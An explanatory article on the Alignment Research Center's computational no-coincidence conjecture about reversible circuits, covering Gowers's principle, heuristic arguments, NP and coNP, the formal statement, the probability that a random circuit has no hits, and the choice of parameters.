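# The computational no-coincidence conjecture for reversible circuits

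## What is the conjecture about, and what must a reader know first?

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an unproved statement in theoretical computer science about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations whose output always determines their input. According to the conjecture, there is a fast algorithm that takes a reversible circuit and a short string of advice, and either accepts or does not. For every circuit with a certain very unlikely property, some advice string would make the algorithm accept, but for at least 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice string would.

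The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to do theoretical work on AI safety. Its researchers formulated the conjecture in 2023, and Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, published it on 14 February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture matters to ARC's work on explaining the behaviour of neural networks, but it is purely mathematical. Neyman presents it as a formal version, in a restricted setting, of an informal principle from the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

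### Gowers's no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians often feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) looked for the reasons for this confidence, and one of his main examples is the decimal expansion of π. A number is normal if every digit makes up a tenth of its expansion in the long run, every pair of digits a hundredth, and so on for longer sequences. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote, they had no proof and could not even rule out that every digit of π from some point onwards is a 0 or a 1.

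Computers had by then produced 62.8 trillion digits of π without any sign of a pattern. Finitely many digits cannot show how the infinitely many later ones behave, so Gowers adds a two-step argument. First, if π is not normal, there must be a reason for the bias. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that is clear within the first million digits. The first step rests on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics", there is a reason for it. Neyman gives the example of a π in which 11 per cent of all digits are 3s, instead of 10 per cent. Random digits would not keep up that excess for ever, and one would expect that somebody could in principle explain it.

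The number e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. Someone who didn't know the background would consider this a coincidence, with odds of around a trillion to one against it. It happens because number theory gives a natural way to write e^(π√163) as a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose remaining terms are all extremely small.

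A "reason" in Gowers's sense can be an argument that is "not necessarily rigorous". ARC uses the term heuristic argument for reasoning that makes a claim plausible without proving it. Such an argument typically treats quantities as independent until someone points out a structure that links them. One example concerns Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Near a large number n, roughly one number in log n is prime, so one can estimate how many ways n splits into two primes by pretending that each number is prime with that probability. One then corrects for structure. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p cannot be a multiple of 3, so it is more likely to be prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, about half of all primes p make n − p a multiple of 3, which rules out nearly all of those splits. Even multiples of 3 should therefore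 split in about twice as many ways as other even numbers of similar size. Actual counts agree closely with such estimates, but this does not prove the conjecture.

Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements, since anyone can construct an arbitrary statement that happens to be true. He also suggests a stronger version, in which greater coincidences have, on average, explanations that are easier to find. ARC's conjecture limits how long the explanation can be, but not how hard it is to find.

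Neyman mentions one more coincidence, Chebyshev's bias, for which mathematicians had a reason long before they had a proof. Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In the long run the two classes have equal shares of the primes, yet the remainder-3 class is usually slightly ahead. Up to 100, it has thirteen primes and the other class has eleven. The heuristic explanation is that the two classes stay roughly balanced when each prime counts as one and each square of a prime counts as half. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the remainder-1 class needs fewer primes to balance the other.

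In 2025 Neyman wrote that the only proofs of the bias assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function that encodes the primes. That has partly changed, because on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised form for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in classes such as these. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed a full set of computer checks.

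How much this settles depends on how one states the bias. Chebyshev's own version, from 1853, sums over the odd primes, with a plus sign for remainder 1 modulo 4, a minus sign for remainder 3, and weights that decrease towards zero for large primes. He conjectured that the total tends to minus infinity as the weights are made to decrease more slowly. *Fujii's development on Chebyshev's conjecture* (Platt and Trudgian, 2018) recounts that Hardy, Littlewood and Landau showed this to be equivalent to the generalised hypothesis for the one L-function involved, so it is now a theorem. *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence* (Hayani, 2025) proves another version, which gives each prime p weight 1/√p. With these weights, the primes with remainder 3 lead at almost every point, and their lead grows like half of log log x. Heuristically, the coefficient comes from counting square roots modulo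 4, where 1 has two and 3 has none.

The unweighted count is harder. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the lead changes infinitely often. In 1994 Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated that the class of 3 leads about 99.59 per cent of the time, on a logarithmic scale. Their calculation also assumes that the heights of the zeros satisfy no linear relation with rational coefficients, a hypothesis that Alpöge's result does not include. Mathematicians therefore have good reason to believe in this form of the bias, but still have only a conditional proof.

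### Circuits and reversible gates

Gowers's principle covers all of mathematics and leaves "outrageous", "coincidence" and "reason" undefined. To get a statement that is either true or false, ARC narrowed the domain to Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Wires carry the bits, and each gate reads the bits on a few wires and outputs new ones. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. For example, the four-gate circuit (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) outputs 1 exactly when a and b differ. The size of a circuit is essentially its number of gates.

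The domain is narrow but expressive. ARC gives Goldbach's conjecture as an example. Consider a circuit that reads five numbers k, p, q, a and b in binary and outputs 1 if p + q = 2k and the product ab equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture then becomes the statement that for every k above 1 there are p and q for which the circuit outputs 1 whatever a and b are, as long as both exceed 1. (A circuit has a fixed number of wires, so one needs a family of circuits, one for each size of k.)

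An AND gate destroys information. If its output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs and never sends two different inputs to the same output, so its output always reveals its input. Mathematicians call such a map a bijection. NOT is a reversible gate on one bit. The standard example on three bits is the Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, which flips the third bit if the first two are both 1 and otherwise changes nothing:

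| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

Each of the eight strings appears exactly once in the right-hand column, so the gate is one of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings. It only swaps 110 with 111, so applying it twice restores the original bits.

A reversible circuit is a circuit in which every gate is a bijection on the bits it acts on. The whole circuit therefore permutes the set of input strings, rearranging them without merging or losing any. In a circuit on m wires, each gate changes only the bits on its own wires, so one can recover all m earlier bits by undoing the gate on those wires and copying the rest. Each gate is thus a bijection on all 2^m strings, and one can invert the circuit by undoing its gates in reverse order. For example, suppose a circuit on three wires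 applies NOT to the first wire and then a Toffoli gate to all three. The input 010 becomes 110 and then 111. Undoing the gates takes 111 back to 110 and then to 010, so no other input could have led to 111.

A reversible circuit can compute whatever an ordinary circuit can, provided it has some spare wires set to fixed values. The third wire of a Toffoli gate ends up carrying the AND of the other two if it starts at 0, and the opposite of their AND, called NAND, if it starts at 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any Boolean circuit.

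A reversible circuit that is easy to invert can still be very hard to analyse, because the property in ARC's conjecture constrains only a third of the input bits and a third of the output bits. Anyone with a complete output string can run the circuit backwards to find the input. But if only 100 of the output bits on a 300-wire circuit are fixed, there are 2^200 possible output strings, far too many to run back one at a time.

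### NP, coNP and certificates

Complexity theory studies how much effort computational problems require. An algorithm counts as efficient, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The theory also has a standard way of describing questions that are hard to answer but whose answers may be easy to check. For example, Gowers asks his readers to find the two prime factors of 35,873,023. The search is tedious by hand, but anyone given the answer, 5,347 and 6,709, can confirm it with one long multiplication.

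The usual example of a yes-or-no question with this feature is whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values for its variables makes it true. Take the formula (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT y OR NOT z). The choice x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 makes all three brackets true, so the formula is satisfiable, and the string 101 is a certificate of this. Anyone can check the certificate without knowing how it was found. A formula with thousands of variables may take a very long time to solve, but a satisfying choice of values is short and quick to check.

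A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a polynomial-time algorithm can check proposed certificates for its instances. The algorithm reads an instance together with a certificate, and it must accept at least one certificate of polynomial length if the answer is yes and none if the answer is no.

The formula (x OR y) AND (x OR NOT y) AND (NOT x OR y) AND (NOT x OR NOT y) is unsatisfiable, because each bracket rules out one of the four possible choices for x and y. With two variables, one can try every choice. With 300 variables there are 2^300 choices, about 2 followed by ninety zeros, and a list showing that each of them fails would be too long to be useful as a certificate. Sometimes a short certificate exists. For example, if the four brackets above occur inside a huge formula, pointing them out proves that the whole formula is unsatisfiable, however many other variables it has.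 It is an open question whether every unsatisfiable formula has a comparably short certificate, in a format that one efficient algorithm can check.

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable certificates. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable is one such problem, because a satisfying choice of values proves that the answer is "no". This problem is also coNP-hard, meaning that one can efficiently translate every problem in coNP into it. If every unsatisfiable formula had a short, checkable certificate of unsatisfiability, then every "yes" answer to a problem in coNP would have one too, and NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP.

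The property in ARC's conjecture resembles unsatisfiability, in that a single input of the wrong kind refutes it, while confirming it seems to require ruling out exponentially many inputs. The advice string works like a certificate, since it can be different for every circuit and only has to exist, however hard it is to find. (Complexity theorists often use "advice" differently, for a string that depends only on the length of the input.) ARC describes the conjecture as a much weaker version of NP = coNP. It is weaker because advice may lead the algorithm to accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones, whereas an ordinary certificate must never succeed for an object that lacks the property.

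## What exactly does the conjecture say?

The conjecture is about reversible circuits on 3n wires, where n can be any positive whole number. Call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and the circuit sends it to an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit has property P if it has no hits. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string π, accepts or rejects, and meets two requirements:

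- Completeness: for every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- Soundness: for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such string.

Completeness requires that P(C) ⇒ ∃π V(C, π) = 1 for all C, where ∃ means "there exists" and 1 means "accept". Soundness requires that Pr[∃π V(C, π) = 1] ≤ 0.01 for random C.

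Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since an algorithm that always accepts is complete and one that always rejects is sound. Testing a few thousand inputs and accepting if none is a hit would accept nearly every random circuit. In a typical random circuit, an input ending in n zeros has a chance of only about 2^−n of being a hit, which for n = 100 is less than one in 10^30. A stricter algorithm could accept only if the advice is a formal proof that C has P. It would never accept a circuit with a hit, but it would be complete only if every circuit with P had a short proof. Because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, the existence of such proofs would imply NP = coNP.

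### Property P on three wires and on 300

For n = 1 the circuit has three wires, and four inputs end in a zero: 000, 010, 100 and 110. A single NOT gate on the third wire changes the last bit of each to 1, so this circuit has P. The Toffoli gate sends 110 to 111 but leaves 000 unchanged, so it does not have P, since P fails if even one input ending in zero gives an output ending in zero. The values on the other two output wires don't matter.

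Checking P on three wires means trying four inputs. In general, n of the 3n input bits are fixed at zero and the other 2n are free, so there are 2^(2n) inputs to try. For n = 100, that is about 1.6 × 10^60.

One can think of the last n wires as the spare wires, all starting at 0, that a reversible circuit needs in order to simulate an ordinary circuit. A hit is then an input for which all the spare wires return to 0 at the end, and a circuit with P has no hits.

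The conjecture is only about the property P, but the informal principle behind it is much broader. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026) illustrates the principle with a random reversible circuit that turns out to compute the identity, returning every input unchanged. Such a circuit is as far from having P as possible, since every input ending in n zeros is a hit, but it would need an explanation just as much as a circuit with P.

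### One verifier, and separate advice for each circuit

The conjecture quantifies over V before it quantifies over circuits, so a single algorithm has to work for all circuits of all sizes. If V could vary from circuit to circuit, the conjecture would be nearly trivial, because one could choose an algorithm that always accepts for each circuit with P and one that always rejects for each of the others.

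The advice is chosen after the circuit, so it can be different for each one. If all circuits on 300 wires had to share one string, that string could contain general facts about such circuits but nothing specific to the circuit V is checking, so V would have to recognise P with almost no help.

The conjecture claims only that the right string exists, not that there is a way to find it. ARC later came to see this as a limitation in a related setting. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) introduces the matching sampling principle, which concerns algorithms that estimate the average output of a neural network or another function. Given a suitable explanation of the network, such an algorithm should do at least as well as one that runs the network on random inputs for a similar length of time. The main version of the principle requires only that the explanation exist. ARC concedes that this version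 is "not very useful" on its face, and adds another in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network is being trained.

The advice must be limited in length because V's running time may grow with the length of everything it reads. A string of 2^(2n) arbitrary symbols would give V enough time to try every relevant input itself. For the same reason, the conjecture is easy for circuits on 3n wires with more than 2^(2n) gates, which V has time to check completely without advice. The hard cases are circuits with far fewer gates than there are inputs to try.

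A polynomial limit is generous, since it would allow advice as long as the square or the tenth power of the circuit's size. ARC thinks the conjecture is probably true even for advice of quasi-linear length, meaning the circuit's size times some power of its logarithm. For a circuit described in a million bits, one logarithmic factor would allow about 20 million bits of advice, whereas a quadratic limit would allow a trillion. *Competing with sampling* uses a still tighter limit, a constant multiple of the size of the network's parameters. ARC's philosophical reason for this limit is that it would itself be an outrageous coincidence if an object had much more non-redundant structure than its own size.

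Soundness, by contrast, covers every advice string. For a typical random circuit, V must reject with each of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. V can enforce the length limit by rejecting any longer string. A string that only encodes the claim "this circuit has P" is therefore useless, because the same string can be supplied with any other circuit.

In the matching sampling principle, an explanation could also succeed trivially by stating the network's average output. ARC prevents this by having the algorithm answer randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list all the answers. The algorithm does not have to check whether the explanation is accurate. V does have to check its advice, because the advice may come from someone who wants V to accept a random circuit with plenty of hits, and V must reject 99 per cent of random circuits whatever advice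 it is given.

### Which circuits count as random

To define soundness precisely, one must specify how to draw a random circuit. In ARC's example, the circuit has n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group. Each gate is an independent, uniformly random choice from the 40,320 bijections on three-bit strings.

Such a circuit has n³ gates. With n = 100, it has 300 wires, 10,000 layers and a million gates. Specifying a gate takes 27 bits for its three wires and 16 bits for its bijection, so the whole circuit fits into about 43 million bits, or a little over five megabytes. A table of its outputs would need 2^300 lines.

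*Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) also uses random three-bit reversible gates, but in its main result each layer connects neighbouring wires in a fixed pattern, so only the gates are random. ARC thinks the choice of distribution over circuits probably matters little, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well.

The distribution appears only in the soundness requirement. Completeness covers every reversible circuit with P, whatever its depth, wiring or gates. Under ARC's example distribution, a circuit with n² + 1 layers never occurs, so V can accept all such circuits immediately without affecting soundness. If one takes the example literally, the only difficult circuits are those that have P and the same outward form as random ones, because V must accept them while rejecting nearly all the circuits that look like them.

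### Circuits that V may accept by mistake

Completeness allows no exceptions. V would fail if a single family of circuits with P, with one member for each n, had no polynomial-length advice that V accepts, even if such circuits practically never arose by chance. Soundness is much less strict, because V may accept circuits that have hits, as long as at most 1 per cent of random circuits have any advice that makes V accept them.

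ARC considers some of these mistakes inevitable. A structure that makes it plausible that a circuit has P may also occur in circuits that happen to have a hit, and V may be unable to tell them apart. As Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) point out in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, far fewer than 1 per cent of random circuits have P, so nearly all of the 1 per cent that V is allowed to accept can be circuits with hits.

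So the advice need not be a proof. ARC calls it valid if it gives "compelling evidence" that the circuit may have P. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, adds that the conjecture has no built-in proof system. V only has to use the advice to tell circuits that might have P from random ones, without having to check it step by step as a proof.

ARC hopes for a verifier that gives "compelling evidence" of P, but the formal requirements are weaker. Suppose that one random circuit in a billion has P, and that V can be made to accept 1 per cent of random circuits, given suitable advice. Acceptance then establishes that a random circuit belongs to an unusual 1 per cent, which raises the chance of P a hundredfold, from one in a billion to one in ten million, but P is still almost certainly false.

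The advice also doesn't have to be an explanation that a person could read. ARC acknowledges that some verifier might meet both requirements using advice that can't naturally be interpreted as describing the circuit's structure. ARC hopes for a verifier that does rely on structure, but either kind would make the conjecture true. Even a structural explanation could be unreadable. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects explanations of neural networks to be in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to humans, because an algorithm will read them.

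### The conjecture in terms of sets

The conjecture is equivalent to the statement that some set in NP contains every circuit that has P but at most 1 per cent of random circuits. The circuits that V accepts with at least one advice string of permitted length form a set in NP, with the advice strings as certificates. Conversely, every set in NP has a verifier of this kind.

The complement of A, the set of circuits that V rejects whatever the advice, is in coNP. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to the claim that some set in coNP contains at least 99 per cent of random circuits and no circuit with P.

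The set of circuits with P is in coNP, because a hit is a short certificate that a circuit lacks P. If NP equalled coNP, this set would also be in NP and could serve as A. ARC's conjecture requires only a somewhat larger set in NP that contains all the circuits with P, and the 1 per cent limits how much larger it can be.

### Two readings of the 99 per cent

ARC's wording applies the 99 per cent requirement to all random circuits, including the few for which P is true. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist and engineer, suggested to ARC that the clause should cover only random circuits for which P is false. V has to accept circuits for which P is true, so it seems odd to count those acceptances against it.

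The difference is clearest when 99 per cent is changed to 100. ARC remarks that the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. But ARC's wording would then be contradictory, since V would have to reject every random circuit, including those with P, which it must also accept. Under De Bona's wording, V would have to accept exactly the circuits with P, as ARC's remark requires.

De Bona's post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* calls the revised version "weak" because the original implies it. Suppose a share α of random circuits have P, and V can accept a share β of the circuits without P. The total share that V can accept is then α + (1 − α)β. ARC's wording limits this total to 1 per cent, while De Bona's applies the same limit only to β. The total is never smaller than β, so any V that meets ARC's requirement also meets De Bona's. But a V that meets De Bona's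 requirement could still accept up to 0.01 + 0.99α of all random circuits, slightly more than ARC's allows.

The difference matters when n = 1, because V can then easily meet De Bona's requirement by trying the four inputs ending in 0, but cannot meet ARC's. ARC's example distribution produces a single gate, which is a uniformly random bijection on three-bit strings. The gate has P if it sends the four inputs ending in 0 to the four outputs ending in 1. Of the 40,320 bijections, 4! × 4! = 576 do this, or one in 70. V must accept all of these, about 1.4 per cent of random circuits, which is more than ARC's requirement allows. ARC's version therefore makes sense only for sufficiently large n.

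Hilton replied that the two versions are equivalent if the share of random circuits with P tends to zero as n grows. Strictly, a gap of 0.99α remains, but it also tends to zero, and ARC's reasoning does not depend on the threshold being exactly 99 per cent. Hilton considers it very likely that the share tends to zero. If it did not, P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Hilton was happy with either version and agreed that De Bona's is a bit more natural.

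Dunbar and Aaronson state a version of the conjecture for neural networks, using a property that is not rare. They replace the circuit with a randomly initialised network that has n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. They replace P with the property that no input made up of 1s and −1s produces an output whose n entries are all negative. The rest follows ARC's wording, including the 99 per cent clause.

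For any one input, each output entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, so all n are negative with probability 2^−n. There are 2^n inputs, so on average one of them gives an all-negative output. If different inputs behave roughly independently, as Dunbar and Aaronson intend, the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V would then have to accept more than a third of random networks, contradicting the 99 per cent clause. De Bona's wording would remove the contradiction, but a property that more than a third of networks have by chance needs no explanation. A better repair would be to consider only half of the output entries. On average 2^(n/2) inputs would then make all of those entries negative, so a network with no such input would be surprising.

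## Why was this property of a circuit chosen, and how unlikely is it by chance?

P is rare because a random circuit has many chances to violate it. Each of the 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros has a 2^−n chance of being a hit, so a random circuit has 2^n hits on average, or about 1.3 × 10^30 for n = 100.

For ARC's example distribution, this average is exact. A uniformly random bijection on three bits sends any given string to each of the eight possible strings with equal probability. The gates in a layer are independent, so the first layer turns any given input into a uniformly random string of 3n bits, and the later layers keep it uniform. The last n output bits are therefore all zero with probability exactly 2^−n.

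The average does not show how often a circuit has no hits, because some circuits might have huge numbers of them and others none. To estimate that chance, the Alignment Research Center treats the circuit as a uniformly random permutation of the 2^(3n) strings. It justifies this by a separate conjecture that random reversible circuits of moderate depth are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell them from uniformly random ones from inputs and outputs alone.

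### The chance of having no hits

If the inputs were independent, each would miss with probability 1 − 2^−n, and all of them would miss with probability

(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The right-hand side comes from dividing the inputs into 2^n batches of 2^n inputs each. Each batch contains one hit on average and has a chance of about 1/e of containing none. P requires every batch to contain none, which has a probability of about (1/e)^(2^n).

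The inputs are not quite independent, since a permutation never sends two inputs to the same output. For the exact formula, let N = 2^(3n) be the number of strings and K = 2^(2n) the number that end in n zeros. The first of the K inputs misses if it goes to one of the N − K outputs that do not end in n zeros. The second then has N − K − 1 such outputs left, out of N − 1, and so on. The chance that all K inputs miss is

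(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − 2K + 1)/(N − K + 1).

For n = 1, the probability is 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6 × 1/5 = 1/70, the same as the result from counting bijections. For n = 2, the product has sixteen factors, from 48/64 down to 33/49, and is about 0.0046.

| n | Inputs ending in n zeros | Average number of hits | e^(−2^n) | Exact chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.0143 (1 in 70) |
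| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.0046 (1 in 217) |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00010 (1 in 9,500) |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | 1.1 × 10^−7 | 3.8 × 10^−8 (1 in 26 million) |

The exact chance is lower because each miss uses up an output that does not end in n zeros, so the remaining inputs are slightly more likely to hit. As n grows, the ratio between the last two columns approaches e, about 2.7, which hardly matters for numbers this small. For n = 10, the chance is about 1 in 10^445. For n = 100, it is 1 in a number with about 5.5 × 10^29 digits.

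The true share of random circuits with P must be much higher than this, as the Alignment Research Center acknowledges. There are far fewer circuits of this size than permutations, and some of these circuits have P, such as the one that applies NOT to every wire.

A single wire is enough to show how large the difference is. Suppose that every gate on one of the last n wires either leaves that wire's bit alone or always flips it, whatever the other bits are, and that the number of flips is odd. If the bit starts at 0, it ends at 1, so the circuit has P. Of the 40,320 bijections, 576 leave a given bit alone and another 576 always flip it, so one in 35 does one or the other. Over n² layers, a given wire therefore has a ½ × 35^(−n²) chance of this happening. For n = 100 that is about 10^−15,441, which is still far larger than e^(−2^100).

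For n ≥ 8, this one kind of structure is already more likely than P is under the random-permutation model. Someone who draws a large random circuit and finds that it has P should therefore suspect some structure rather than luck.

### Counting circuits against the odds

Completeness requires V to accept every circuit with P. Even if structured circuits vastly outnumbered the lucky ones, V would still need advice for each lucky one, and that circuit might have no structure for the advice to describe. ARC therefore wanted a property so unlikely that one would not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

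Hilton has explained the choice of P in terms of bits of selection. Selecting one of 1,024 possibilities takes 10 bits. If each has a 1 per cent chance of some feature, about ten will have it, so finding one that does needs no explanation. A coincidence is outrageous only if its probability is far below 2^−s, where s is the number of bits used to select the case. Here the case is a circuit, so the probability that a random circuit satisfies P has to be lower than the probability of picking one particular circuit at random.

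For n = 16, a circuit in ARC's distribution has 48 wires and 256 layers of 16 gates. There are 48!/(6^16 × 16!) ≈ 2^117 ways to divide the wires into groups of three and 40,320^16 ≈ 2^245 ways to choose the bijections. Specifying one layer therefore takes about 362 bits, and specifying all 256 takes about 92,700. The chance of P is about e^−65,537, or 2^−94,500. Multiplying the number of circuits by this chance gives an expected 2^−1,800 circuits that have P by chance. For n = 15, the same calculation gives 2^28,500 such circuits.

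The crossover moves to n = 17 if one counts every assignment of wires to specific positions on specific gates. For n = 16, there are 48!, or about 2^203, such assignments per layer. This counts the same layer many times, since reordering the gates changes nothing and swapping two inputs of a gate has the same effect as choosing another bijection.

| n | Bits to select a circuit, by groups of wires | Bits to select a circuit, by positions of wires | Bits of improbability of P |
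|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75,800 | 93,500 | 47,300 |
| 16 | 92,700 | 114,600 | 94,500 |
| 17 | 112,000 | 138,700 | 189,100 |

(An event with probability 2^−s has s bits of improbability.)

Beyond the crossover, the gap widens quickly. The improbability of P, measured in bits, doubles whenever n increases by one, while the number of bits in a circuit grows only slightly faster than n³. For n = 100, P has about 1.8 × 10^30 bits of improbability, and the circuit fits into 43 million bits. The expected number of circuits that satisfy P by chance stays tiny even when summed over the infinitely many values of n beyond the crossover. By the first method of counting, n = 17 adds about 2^−77,000 to the expected number, and larger values add even less.

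Lucky circuits with n up to 15 are not a problem for the conjecture, because V can check every relevant input. There are at most 2^30 of these per circuit, about a billion, and since that limit is a constant, checking them all does not affect whether V runs in polynomial time.

Completeness also covers circuits with far more than n³ gates, and a big enough circuit could have P by chance. Such circuits are likely to exist only when descriptions are longer than 2^n bits, because there are otherwise too few circuits to outweigh the odds against P. But if a circuit's description has L bits, with L > 2^n, then the number of relevant inputs, 2^(2n), is less than L². V can then check P by trying them all, which takes time polynomial in the size of the circuit and needs no advice.

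This arithmetic assumes the random-permutation model. Even within the model, it gives only the expected number of circuits that have the property by chance and does not prove that there are none.

### Why 3n wires and n zeros

The choice of 3n wires and n zeros is a compromise between two requirements. For a circuit on m wires, a hit is an input ending in k zeros whose output also ends in k zeros. There are 2^(m−k) inputs ending in k zeros, and each is a hit with probability 2^−k. The expected number of hits is therefore 2^(m−2k), and finding one by trying such inputs at random takes about 2^k tries.

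If k is too small, V can meet the conjecture's requirements by sampling. With 300 wires and k = 10, about one in a thousand relevant inputs to a random circuit is a hit. V could run the circuit on a fixed list of 5,000 relevant inputs, reject if it found a hit, and accept otherwise. It would accept every circuit without hits and only about 0.8 per cent of random circuits. That would satisfy both requirements without using the advice or showing why any circuit has no hits.

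If k is too large, having no hits is no longer an outrageous coincidence. With 300 wires and k = 150, a random circuit has one hit on average, and about 37 per cent of circuits have none. Setting k = 140 is also too large, though less obviously. A random circuit then has about a million hits on average, so the chance of none is about e^−1,000,000, or roughly 2^−1,500,000. But selecting a circuit on 300 wires from ARC's distribution takes about 28 million bits, counting by groups of wires, so around 2^26,000,000 circuits would have no hits by chance, and V would have to accept all of them.

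| Zeros at each end (k), on 300 wires | Tries needed to find a hit | Expected hits | Bits of improbability of no hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 2^280 | 2.8 × 10^84 |
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^100 | 1.8 × 10^30 |
| 137 | 2^137 | 67 million | 97 million |
| 140 | 2^140 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| 150 | 2^150 | 1 | 1.4 |

On 300 wires, 137 is the largest k for which the improbability exceeds the 28 million bits of selection. ARC chose k = 100, a third of the wires, which is well below that limit and still makes random search hopeless. For large circuits, a quarter or two-fifths of the wires would also work. At a third, the expected number of hits equals the number of tries random search needs, and both are 2^n.

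Both the input and the output of a hit must end in zeros because anyone can run a reversible circuit backwards. If only the output had to end in zeros, every circuit would have hits, and one could find them by choosing any such output and undoing the gates. If the output had to end in 100 zeros but the input in only 10, one could run the circuit backwards from random outputs ending in 100 zeros, and about one in a thousand would lead to an input ending in 10 zeros. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on whichever of the two has fewer required zeros.

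If circuits were built only from Toffoli gates, an algorithm that always rejects would satisfy the conjecture. A Toffoli gate leaves 000 unchanged, so every such circuit sends the all-zero input to the all-zero output, and none has P. ARC's distribution avoids this by drawing gates from all 40,320 bijections on three bits, most of which change 000.

### Computing the identity: rarer, but too easy to test

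P has to be improbable, but other properties are even less probable. One is computing the identity, the example that Michael Winer of ARC used in 2026. Only one of the (2^N)! permutations of the strings on N wires is the identity, so in the random-permutation model the chance is 1/(2^N)!. On three wires, this is 1 in 40,320, compared with 1 in 70 for P. On 300 wires, the denominator has about 1.8 × 10^92 digits, compared with about 5.5 × 10^29 for P.

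The conjecture would be trivial if the property were computing the identity, because V could meet both requirements without using its advice. V could run the circuit on a single input and accept if the output matched the input. Every circuit that computes the identity would pass this test, and a random circuit from ARC's distribution would pass with probability exactly 2^−3n, which is already 1 in 512 for n = 3.

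Deciding whether a reversible circuit computes the identity is coNP-complete, so the identity is not easy to recognise in general. Some circuits alter only a few inputs, and a test on one input will usually miss the difference. V would wrongly accept such circuits, but they are so rare among random ones that V can still meet the 99 per cent requirement.

P differs from the identity in how a typical random circuit violates it. A random circuit alters almost every input, so any test shows that it does not compute the identity. It also violates P an enormous number of times, with about 2^n hits, but these are spread among 2^(2n) inputs. For n = 100, somebody who tried 10^15 of them would have a chance of less than one in 10^15 of finding a hit. ARC needed a property with so many expected violations that their absence is outrageous, but with violations so sparse that V can't simply find one.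 (Its earlier candidates, for ordinary circuits, ran into trouble on one or both counts.)

### What if there were a fast way to find hits?

V can read the whole circuit, so some algorithm cleverer than random sampling might use the gates to find a hit in polynomial time. If it succeeded for at least 99 per cent of random circuits, V could run it, reject if it found a hit and accept otherwise. V would then accept every circuit with P, because those have no hits, and reject at least 99 per cent of random circuits. The conjecture would be true, but we would learn nothing from it about explanations. The Alignment Research Center allows for a similar possibility, a "clever sampling-based verifier", and says it would want to revise the conjecture in that case.

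The pseudorandomness conjecture does not rule this out, because it applies only to observers who see just inputs and outputs. The closest practical evidence comes from cryptography, where researchers have spent years on nearly the same search problem.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string, and it should be infeasible to find a message with a given hash. One common design, the sponge, keeps a string of b bits, called the state, and repeatedly applies a fixed permutation to it. Before each application, it mixes a block of the message into part of the state. The other c bits, called the capacity, start at zero and are changed only by the permutation. The first input to the permutation therefore ends in c zeros, and an attacker who wants a particular hash must find an input of this form whose output has certain prescribed bits.

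Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues (2010) call this the constrained-input constrained-output (CICO) problem in *Keccak sponge function family*, which describes the sponge that later became the SHA-3 hashing standard. If v input bits and w output bits of a b-bit permutation are fixed, they expect 2^(b−v−w) solutions. An attacker who ignores how the permutation works needs about 2^w tries working forwards from the input, or 2^v working backwards from the output. With b = 3n and v = w = n, this gives 2^n solutions and about 2^n tries, the same as for ARC's circuits.

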